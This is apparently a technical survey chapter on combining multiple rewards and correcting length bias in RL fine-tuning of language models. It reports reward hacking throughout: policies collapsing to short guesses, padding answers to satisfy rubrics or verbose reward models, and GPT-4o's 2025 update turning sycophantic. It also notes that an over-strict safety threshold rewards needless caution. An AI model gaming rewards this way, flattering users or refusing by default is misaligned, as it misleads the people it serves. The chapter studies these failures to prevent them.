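*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a looser limit of 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. The rate changed clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

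### Weights that change during training

The adaptive method in the table, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each reward it tracks a running mean μ, a standard deviation σ and the latest change in the mean, Δ. From these it computes three signals, using softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive:

- Shortfall, softplus(5 × (average of all the means − μ)), is large when a reward lags behind the others.
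- Volatility, 1 + σ/μ, is large when a reward varies a lot for its level.
- Progress, softplus(−5Δ), is large when a reward has stalled or is falling.

AMRP multiplies the three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1. Suppose every score is 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and none of these averages is changing. The shortfall signal is 2.13 for accuracy and 0.31 for each of the others, and the volatility signal is 2.53 for accuracy and 1.33 for each of the others. The weights are then about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. A correct answer that fails on format and length now earns 2.6, and a wrong one that passes both earns 0.4.

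In the table, format and length scores end about 25 points lower than under fixed weights. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to hard problems, where the model reasons for longer and reaches the 3,000-token limit before closing the required tags. This may be a good trade for a maths tutor but a poor one for software that must parse every answer.

Each signal's contribution is uncertain. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points. But a run that differed from the standard one only in its starting weights scored 57.4 instead of 60.7, even though AMRP by default replaces those weights after one step. Differences of three or four points could therefore be mostly noise, though the 23-point gap between adaptive and fixed equal weights is much too large to explain that way.

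Simpler rules for adjusting the weights help less. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) test two in *DRBO*. One raises the weight of the lowest-scoring reward, and the other favours the reward that is improving fastest. On their own task of answering questions with citations, the two rules changed Llama-2-7B's average score by between −0.9 and +1.5 points compared with equal weights. In the maths comparison, the rules reached accuracies of 43.5 and 51.2, above fixed weights but below the untrained model. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also reports better trade-offs than fixed weights, across several algorithms and model families.

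All these rules respond to how a reward behaves in training, without checking whether it is a good measure. If a factuality score lags because its checker gives credit only to heavily qualified answers, AMRP will raise the weight on that score and so increase hedging.

### Normalising each reward before adding

When GRPO computes advantages from a sum of rewards, the reward that varies most within the group largely determines them. If helpfulness scores differ by two points and safety scores by a tenth of a point, safety has little effect on the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (2025) fixes this by subtracting the group mean from each reward and dividing by that reward's standard deviation before adding, so that all the rewards contribute evenly. GDPO does the same and then rescales the sum across the whole batch.

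Normalising each reward separately also preserves differences that are lost when the rewards are summed first. Suppose a group has two answers, one that earns neither of two rewards and one that earns either one or both. GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Before the batch rescaling, GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard competition set, the model trained with GDPO got 53.1% right and exceeded the limit in 0.2% of its answers. With GRPO, the figures were 50.2% and 2.1%. The original model got 55.4% right but exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers. With both methods, a smaller model learned the easier length reward first, reaching the maximum length score within about 100 steps while its accuracy dipped.

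Other tests gave mixed results for normalisation. With fixed equal weights, Yuan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 52.5 for GDPO and 37.5 for GRPO. With the 200-token limit, Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO collapsed as the plain sum did, solving 21.7% of problems. The tighter limit may explain the difference, because it leaves the model little room for working.

Normalisation can also magnify a trivial reward. Suppose three of four answers are correct, and the fourth is wrong but earns a style bonus of 0.2 for padding. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, so GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of −1.73. Normalising each reward before adding them gives the wrong answer −1.73 for correctness and +1.73 for style, and each correct answer +0.58 for correctness and −0.58 for style. All four advantages are then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Normalising makes most sense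 when the rewards should have roughly equal influence and differ only in scale.

### A sum, a product and a constraint

Combining rewards in some way other than adding them can reverse the ranking of the same answers. Suppose a user asks how to remove mould from a bathroom wall, and two reward models each score three replies from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Safety of at least 0.7 |
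|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for using bleach, no warnings | 1.0 | 0.3 | **1.3** | 0.30 | Fails |
| Brief instructions and a reminder to open a window | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | **0.36** | Fails |
| A warning about fumes and advice to hire a professional | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.24 | **Passes** |

The full instructions get the highest sum because their helpfulness makes up for their low safety score. The balanced reply gets the highest product, and any reply with a zero on either score would get a product of zero. Only the evasive reply meets the constraint. If the threshold were lowered to 0.5, the brief instructions would also meet it and would win because they are more helpful, so a threshold set slightly too high rewards needless caution.

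Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero, which scores from reward models fitted to comparisons don't have. Adding 5 to every score in the table would leave the ranking by sum unchanged, but the full instructions would then rank first by product, at 31.8 to 31.4. Developers therefore have to map such scores onto a fixed range before multiplying, and the choice of range affects the ranking.

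### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Gating makes one reward conditional on another. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With gating, lowering the weight on the length reward steadily loosened the limit, as expected.

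The gate in *Multi-Reward Hacking* has the form

total = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the totals are zero and brevity has no effect on the update. Under the 200-token reward, the gated model solved 58.1% of problems with answers averaging 175 tokens. Its accuracy was about five percentage points lower than that of the model trained on correctness alone, and its answers were 44% shorter.

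Multiplying the correctness and length scores would give 0 to a correct answer that is too long. Li and colleagues tested the minimum of the two scores, which equals the product when each is 0 or 1. The model collapsed to nine-token guesses and solved 21.9% of the problems. Full solutions over the length limit scored 0, so a lucky guess was probably the easiest way to get any reward.

A penalty can also be limited to certain conditions. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, used a plain sum of rewards to train models that read images and text. The models drifted towards overly short answers, so they received a penalty for brevity, but only when an answer was wrong and shorter than the shortest correct one in the group.

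Gating requires choosing which reward comes first. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the policy least per token, because they expect an exploitable reward to pull the model into strange new behaviour. This method picked correctness every time, but the other rewards were artificial and easy to exploit. Polite refusals and caveats are already common in most starting models, so a safety reward could be easy to exploit and still move the policy very little. Correctness in maths is also unusually easy to check. When the rewards are helpfulness and harmlessness, neither is an obvious choice for the gate.

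### Harmlessness as a constraint

*Safe RLHF* treats harmlessness as a limit to stay within. Its cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Training maximises

average helpfulness − λ × average cost

and adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as it goes. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. When the policy is comfortably safe, extra caution therefore earns less and less, whereas a fixed weight would go on paying for it.

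The researchers compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved both, but by less than the learned multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The later rounds also added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

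The constraint applies to the average safety score, not to each answer. In the bathroom example, a policy that gave the brief instructions half the time and the warning the other half would average exactly 0.7 on safety. It would meet the constraint even though half its replies score below 0.7.

A constraint can also cap a reward that stops being useful above a certain level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with a reference reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent. Raising either reward improved an independent quality score at first and then lowered it. The researchers call this turning point the proxy point, and their method uses learned multipliers to bring each reward to that point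 and keep it there. The best pair of levels differed from the proxy points found by training on each reward alone, because the rewards were correlated.

Capping a helpfulness reward this way could stop a policy from padding its answers once extra detail no longer helps. But finding the cap requires a trusted measure of quality during training, for which Moskovitz and colleagues used other automatic metrics instead of human ratings. When Li and colleagues adapted the method to their maths task with the 200-token reward, the model again collapsed to nine-token guesses.

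### Weights that depend on the prompt

A warning about fumes matters more in an answer about bleach than in one about algebra, but a fixed weight counts safety equally in both. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small additional network uses the prompt to set each score's weight in the sum.

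Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any set of positive weights would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity

Each attribute had its own λ, chosen so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. If a helpfulness score tends to rise by 0.3 for each extra point of verbosity, a λ of about 0.3 removes the trend. The trend is removed only on average and only for the reference data, so the correlation may return on the new answers a policy writes during training.

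ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark in the previous section, while an ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.6. This is evidence only that ArmoRM ranks fixed pairs of answers better, because Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on it. Yuan and colleagues later trained policies on its scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These three scores largely rise together, and adaptive weights beat equal weights by only about half a point. Yuan and colleagues also used ArmoRM to grade the results, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the policies had learned to exploit it.

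### An added reward in ChatGPT

Adding a reward can change a policy's behaviour even if the existing rewards stay the same. OpenAI believes something like this contributed to a faulty update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update, released in April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy down.

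The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no weights or reward curves, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

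## Correcting the reward for answer length

When a helpfulness reward dominates the sum of rewards, the policy's answers usually get longer. Developers can correct for this by subtracting a length penalty from the score, or by changing how the reward model learns or which comparisons it learns from. Each of these corrections can go too far and make answers too short.

### Why longer answers score higher

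Raters choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter. *A Long Way To Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this in three open datasets, WebGPT (human judgments of answers to open-ended questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by readers' upvotes) and RLCD (conversations in which a language model was told to write both good and bad replies). The table also gives the results of a training experiment described below.

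| Dataset | Preferred answer is the longer one | Policy trained on the reward model beats the starting model | Policy trained on length alone beats the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 63% | 64% |

Raters preferred the longer answer in only 56% of the WebGPT pairs, but the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length within sets of eight sampled answers. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair to find out why. The reward model learned almost nothing from most pairs, and the gap between its two scores stayed near zero. The pairs with a large gap were mostly ones in which raters had preferred the longer answer, and most of those it ranked wrongly were ones in which they had preferred the shorter answer. If a reward model can learn little else from its data, its scores will follow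 length closely, even when length predicts the raters' choices only slightly better than chance.

On WebGPT, PPO training raised the average reward by 0.82, almost entirely by making answers longer. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and among answers of similar length the reward rose by only 0.02. On Stack, the reward rose by 0.89 overall and by 0.48 among answers of similar length. Length accounted for less of the gain there partly because answers were already close to the length limit and could not grow much.

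The last column of the table comes from a blunter test. Singhal and colleagues threw out the reward model and trained the policy on

reward = 1 − |length / N − 1|

where N is a target of between 120 and 200 tokens, depending on the dataset. The policy beat the starting model about as often as one trained on a real reward model. In direct comparisons the real reward model still had a small advantage, winning 52% to 57% of the time. Simply picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model worked less well (48% to 57% against an ordinary answer), and on WebGPT and RLCD those answers were longer than the trained policy's. Training on length therefore seems to have changed what the answers contained as well as how long they were.

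The judges in this experiment were language models imitating human annotators, and they may have had the same bias toward longer answers, so the results can't distinguish a real improvement from a shared bias. The experiment also used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the audit by Fein and colleagues found that some current reward models give lower scores to verbose answers on maths problems.

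### Rubrics mostly list things to include

For open-ended questions, some developers now use a rubric instead of a learned reward model. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, each with a weight. One criterion might be "Lists at least three symptoms". A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This avoids the raters' bias toward longer answers, but it can still reward length because a longer answer can meet more criteria.

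Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a large collection of medical and scientific rubrics. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since an expert can list the facts a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might ramble or mislead.

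They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical rubrics with GRPO. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but its share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three frontier models, given the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

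Some of that reversal may come from the judges' instructions. Judges working without the rubric had to score conciseness and mark down long lists that contained several errors. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence criteria and length as a correlation because they did not vary the rubrics' balance.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, changed the reward, using the same model and medical rubrics. With the ordinary rubric reward, answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. Adding two general criteria, one against padding and one against factual errors, reduced the final length only to 8,457. The two criteria probably carry too little weight in a long list to offset the reward that extra content earns on the others.

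Their alternative treats the rubric score as recall, meaning the share of the wanted content that the answer covers, and combines it with precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. To judge necessity, each criterion has one credit to divide equally among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets. With equal weights, the reward is

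2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer meets four of five equally weighted criteria in five sentences, all of them necessary and correct. Its recall is 0.8, its precision is 1 and its reward is 0.89. The policy then adds five more sentences, one of which meets the last criterion. Recall rises to 1 but precision falls to 0.6, so the reward falls to 0.75. Under the ordinary rubric reward, the same addition would have raised the score from 0.8 to 1.

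With this reward, answers averaged 3,533 characters and beat the starting model's 68.0% of the time, compared with a 3.1% win rate under the ordinary reward. Recall was a little lower, at 32.5% instead of 35.7%. A version that gave recall slightly more weight matched the ordinary reward's recall with answers less than half as long. When Ryu and colleagues instead used a simple average of precision and recall, recall fell to 26.2%, because a short answer's high precision can make up for its low recall.

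### Subtracting a penalty or a curve

With a learned reward model, the simplest correction is a flat penalty:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

where α is the price of each token. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed subtracting a fitted curve instead:

corrected reward = reward − typical reward for an answer of that length

The method estimates the typical reward at each length from answers that the reward model has already scored. It fits a straight line to the rewards of the answers closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and uses the line's value at that length as the estimate. The reward model needs no retraining. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored answers were enough to make these estimates.

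The two corrections can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to one question, the fitted curve rises steeply and then flattens, and the penalty is 0.002 per token.

| Answer | Raw score | After flat penalty | Typical reward at that length | After subtracting the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 250 tokens | 1.6 | **1.1** | 1.4 | 0.2 |
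| 600 tokens | **1.9** | 0.7 | 1.5 | **0.4** |

The longest answer has the highest raw score. The flat penalty moves it from first place to last and puts the 250-token answer first. After curve subtraction the longest answer is first again, because it scores 0.4 above the typical answer of its length, a larger margin than the other two have. The ranking under the flat penalty also depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.005 per token the scores are 0.5, 0.35 and −1.1, so the shortest answer ranks first.

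In the same example, a fixed penalty per token is too small for short answers and too large for long ones. Padding an answer from 100 to 250 tokens typically adds 0.5 to the raw score and 0.3 to the penalty, so padding still raises the reward. Going from 250 to 600 tokens typically adds 0.1 to the score and 0.7 to the penalty, which discourages length far more than the bias requires. Subtracting the curve instead makes the typical gain from padding zero at every length.

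Across 33 reward models, Huang and colleagues found that the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.21 with a flat penalty and to 0.02 with the curve subtracted. Using both together raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points, and no model lost more than about one point. They used corrected scores to label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Subtracting the curve raised the length-adjusted win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 for Gemma-2-9B, and the flat penalty achieved most of that gain.

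The penalty was less reliable when reward models were used to rank 184 language models. Reward models use different scales, and a single penalty strength for all of them had no effect on one reward model's ranking and made another's worse. When Singhal and colleagues used a length penalty in PPO, the reward stopped improving on two of their three datasets. Tripling the strength of the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 120 tokens, but the resulting policy won only 45% of comparisons with the uncorrected one.

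Curve subtraction rests on the strong assumption that long and short answers are equally good on average. The whole curve is bias only if this is true. If the typical 250-token answer in the example is better than the typical 100-token answer by 0.3, then 0.3 of the 0.5 difference reflects quality, and the correction removes it along with the 0.2 that is bias.

### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

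A developer who can retrain the reward model can try to keep length out of its score. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two models together to predict the raters' choices. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million parameters, a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, so that it would learn simple patterns such as length and little of the meaning. Training them together reduces the pressure on the main model to learn patterns that the small model already captures. PPO then uses only the main model's score.

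With a policy based on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, this made answers 15% shorter than ordinary PPO did, though they were still 14% longer than before training. Human judges gave the new policy a 57% win rate against the ordinary one. However, score and length were not fully separated, and the correlation between them fell only from 0.26 to 0.24 for the LLaMA-based reward model.

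ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, does the separation within one model. The reward model has two output layers, called heads, that each produce a score:

total score = quality score + length score

The sum of the length score and the quality score has to predict the raters' choices. Additional training terms push the length score's correlation with the token count up and the quality score's correlation with it towards zero. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

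A reward can be biased by length even when its correlation with length is zero, because correlation measures only the linear part of a relationship. If the reward rises up to 100 tokens and declines slowly afterwards, the rise and the decline can cancel out in the correlation, but the policy still gets a higher reward by lengthening its answers from 50 tokens to 100. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found roughly this shape in a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons. The reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped.

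One method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, which allows for a nonlinear relationship between the two. The reward model is then trained to match the raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the small network can fit any new form the length bias takes.

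The ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with raters on 80.7% of pairs in which they preferred the longer answer and 56.9% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The correction changed these figures to 73.6% and 65.7% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged (70.1% before, 69.8% after). Zhao and colleagues then used several reward models to label pairs for DPO. Answers from the policy trained with the ordinary model averaged 254 tokens, compared with 227 for a flat penalty, 244 for ODIN and 174 for the new method. The new method also had the highest length-adjusted win rate against the starting model, at 62.2%, while the other three were between 57.7% and 58.9%. With Gemma-2-9B the order was similar, but the new method led by only 1.5 points.

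### Balanced data and questions that need long answers

The third option is to change the comparisons used to train the reward model. Singhal and colleagues balanced theirs by discarding pairs until, for any difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This worked well on Stack. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on it wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. On WebGPT, little besides length predicted the winner, so the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, and the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

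A gentler change adds comparison pairs to the reward model's training data instead of removing them. In each new pair, the rejected answer to a question is labeled as better than a good answer to an unrelated question, which teaches the reward model that relevance matters more than style. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35 and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 62.5%.

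All these corrections face the objection that some questions need long answers. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect readers to want detail when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, but only a sentence or two when they ask what makes garlic taste hot. A correction that treats both requests the same way will be wrong for one of them.

To measure the damage, they split the WebGPT comparisons by whether raters preferred the longer or the shorter answer, then used PPO to train a policy on each of four reward models. The first two columns of numbers show each reward model's error rate on the two groups. The last column shows how GPT-4o judged each policy against the one trained on the ordinary reward model, excluding ties.

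| Reward model | Errors where raters preferred the longer answer | Errors where raters preferred the shorter answer | Policy's average length in tokens | Wins and losses against the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% and 28% |

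The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens, so balancing the data made answers much shorter than they were before any reinforcement learning. On prompts where raters had preferred the longer answer, the resulting policy lost 56% of its comparisons and won 20%.

Bu and colleagues call the results for balanced data and ODIN overcorrection. If we had only the error rates, I would put it more mildly for the reward models themselves, because a model that ignored length completely should have about the same error rate on both groups, and the gaps here are six or seven percentage points.

 

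The adaptive reward model in the last row keeps both heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

total score = quality score + g(prompt) × length score

Suppose the three answers of 100, 250 and 600 tokens have quality scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and length scores of −1, 0 and 1. For the garlic question, g might be 0, so the shortest answer has the highest total. For a request that needs detail, g might be 0.3, which gives totals of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the longest answer has the highest total.

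On WebGPT the adaptive model was also slightly more accurate overall than the ordinary one (63.2% against 62.2%), but with Llama-3-8B as the base it was slightly less accurate (63.3% against 64.5%). More seriously, the raters' choices determine which pairs count as needing length, so a pair where the rater picked the longer answer out of habit lands in the same group as one where the detail was useful. The third head may therefore learn which prompts bring out the raters' habit as well as which ones need a long answer. GPT-4o's verdicts don't rule this out, since a language-model judge may also favor longer answers.

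### When answers become too short

Answers can also become very short without any length correction. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened when Meta's researchers trained models to decide whether posts broke its content rules. The model was supposed to reason through the policy and then give a verdict, but the reward depended only on the verdict. The reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often to just "true" or "false". Training included no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original style.

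The measured rate of factual errors fell during the same training because shorter explanations contained fewer claims to get wrong. The researchers concluded that the model's reasoning was no better grounded in the policy, so they added a rubric-based reward for the reasoning itself.

The multimodal models that Gulhane and Indurthi trained drifted towards incomplete answers in a similar way, and the nine-token guesses in *Multi-Reward Hacking* came from an explicit reward for brevity. In all three cases, the reward did too little to encourage the part of the answer that readers needed. But average length alone won't identify the problem, because the balanced Stack policy also wrote less than its starting model (148 tokens against 203), and judges preferred it to the ordinary policy.

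### Choosing a correction

The first step is to plot reward against length for answers to the training prompts. If the reward model already gives long answers lower scores, a flat length penalty makes that bias worse. A fitted curve can correct a bias toward either long or short answers.

A flat penalty is reasonable when the developer can't retrain the reward model and the plot is close to a straight line over the lengths the policy produces. The slope of the line is then a sensible starting value for the penalty per token. In the worked example, the slope is about 0.0033 per token between 100 and 250 tokens and 0.0003 between 250 and 600, so no single penalty would suit both ranges and the curve is the better choice. Huang and colleagues tested their curve on answers collected before training. A developer who uses one during reinforcement learning should refit it as the policy's answers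 change.

Retraining the reward model makes more sense when the developer owns the comparisons and expects to train several policies on them. Zhao and colleagues' results favour a method that can fit a curved relationship between length and reward, and Bu and colleagues' favour one that accounts for the prompt, but nobody in these studies compared the two directly. When prompts range from quick facts to detailed explanations, adjusting the correction to the prompt probably matters more than fitting the exact shape of the curve.

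Balancing the data is worth trying even if the developer later uses another method, because it shows how much the reward model has learned besides length. An accuracy of 62% after balancing, as on Stack, leaves a usable signal. If accuracy falls to 53%, as on WebGPT, the model has learned very little about quality from the comparisons, and the developer needs better ones before any correction for length can help.

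## Length normalisation inside the training loss

Answers can get longer even when the reward favours neither long nor short answers. This happens because the loss, the function that training minimises, can give more weight to the tokens of short answers than to those of long ones, or the reverse. Correcting the reward does not remove this effect, and the fix differs between preference training and reinforcement learning.

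### DPO adds up log-probabilities

DPO has no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy π, given the starting model π₀ and a KL penalty, to get the reward:

r(y) = β × log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant for the prompt

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy to give chosen answers a higher reward than rejected ones.

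Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of every token in an answer by 0.01. The implicit reward rises by 0.1 for a 100-token answer and by 0.3 for a 300-token one. The gradient is also a sum over tokens, so the longer answer in a pair usually has more influence on the update.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured answer length after DPO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In Anthropic's comparisons, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still. The data also reflected the raters' slight preference for longer answers, so the loss does not explain all of the growth.

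### A length term and an average

Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward and repeated the DPO derivation. The new loss adds one term to the chosen answer's lead:

lead = (implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected) + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected)

The weight of each pair in the gradient is 1/(1 + e^lead). If the two implicit rewards are equal, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the weight falls to 0.38 when the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and rises to 0.62 when it is 50 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns less from pairs whose chosen answer is longer.

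The length term brought answer lengths close to those of the starting model. At the same β, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on Anthropic's dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The gain was clearer between models whose answers were equally long, where the length term raised win rates by nearly 20% on the dialogues and nearly 15% on the summaries. Ordinary DPO needed a strong KL penalty to keep answers short, while the length term allowed a weaker one.

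Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with an average:

r(y) = (β / length) × log π(y)

The SimPO loss does not use the starting model. It includes a target margin γ for the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, which gives more weight to pairs where the lead is still small. The gradient contains a sum over each answer's tokens, which SimPO divides by the answer's length. A 300-token answer therefore contributes three times as many terms as a 100-token answer, but each term has a third of the weight.

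The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The "base" models had only basic instruction training before this stage, and the "instruct" models were finished chat models.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with length term | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
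| Llama-3-8B instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

In this later test, Park and colleagues' length term made little difference to three of the four models. SimPO did better throughout, and averaging over length seems to be the main reason. Without the averaging, SimPO's win rate on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. That version did worse than DPO because it also lacked DPO's comparison with the starting model, which offsets some of the length bias.

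SimPO achieves better win rates without consistently shortening answers. On AlpacaEval 2, its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's for the Llama-3 instruct model, but up to 26% longer in the other settings. Training Gemma-2-9B with SimPO moved it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and made its AlpacaEval answers 17% longer. All three methods lowered the Llama-3 instruct model's score on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, from 68.7 to between 43.9 and 50.7.

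### Why GRPO tolerates long wrong answers

Unlike DPO, GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, which spreads the same advantage over more tokens in a long answer. GRPO penalises a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 by 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000.

To see why this lengthens answers, suppose the policy can either stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000, and both answers would be wrong. The update lowers the log-probability of stopping with a weight of 0.01 and that of continuing with a weight of 0.001. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the policy shifts towards continuing, even though both answers receive the same reward. When both answers are right, the signs flip and the policy shifts towards stopping. The net effect depends on how often the model is wrong, so answers are most likely to grow on hard prompts.

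Two studies fit this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared versions of a simpler training method and found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared learning from right answers with learning from wrong ones. Removing the length bias did not change its performance trends, so the bias apparently did not explain the accuracy differences it found.

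DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, and the model's answers grew steadily longer. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of the growth may come from the loss.

They also found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and dividing by that length is harmless.

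### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO

Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO, divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. It also does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which matters for teaching a model to abstain.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward of 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but mostly stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

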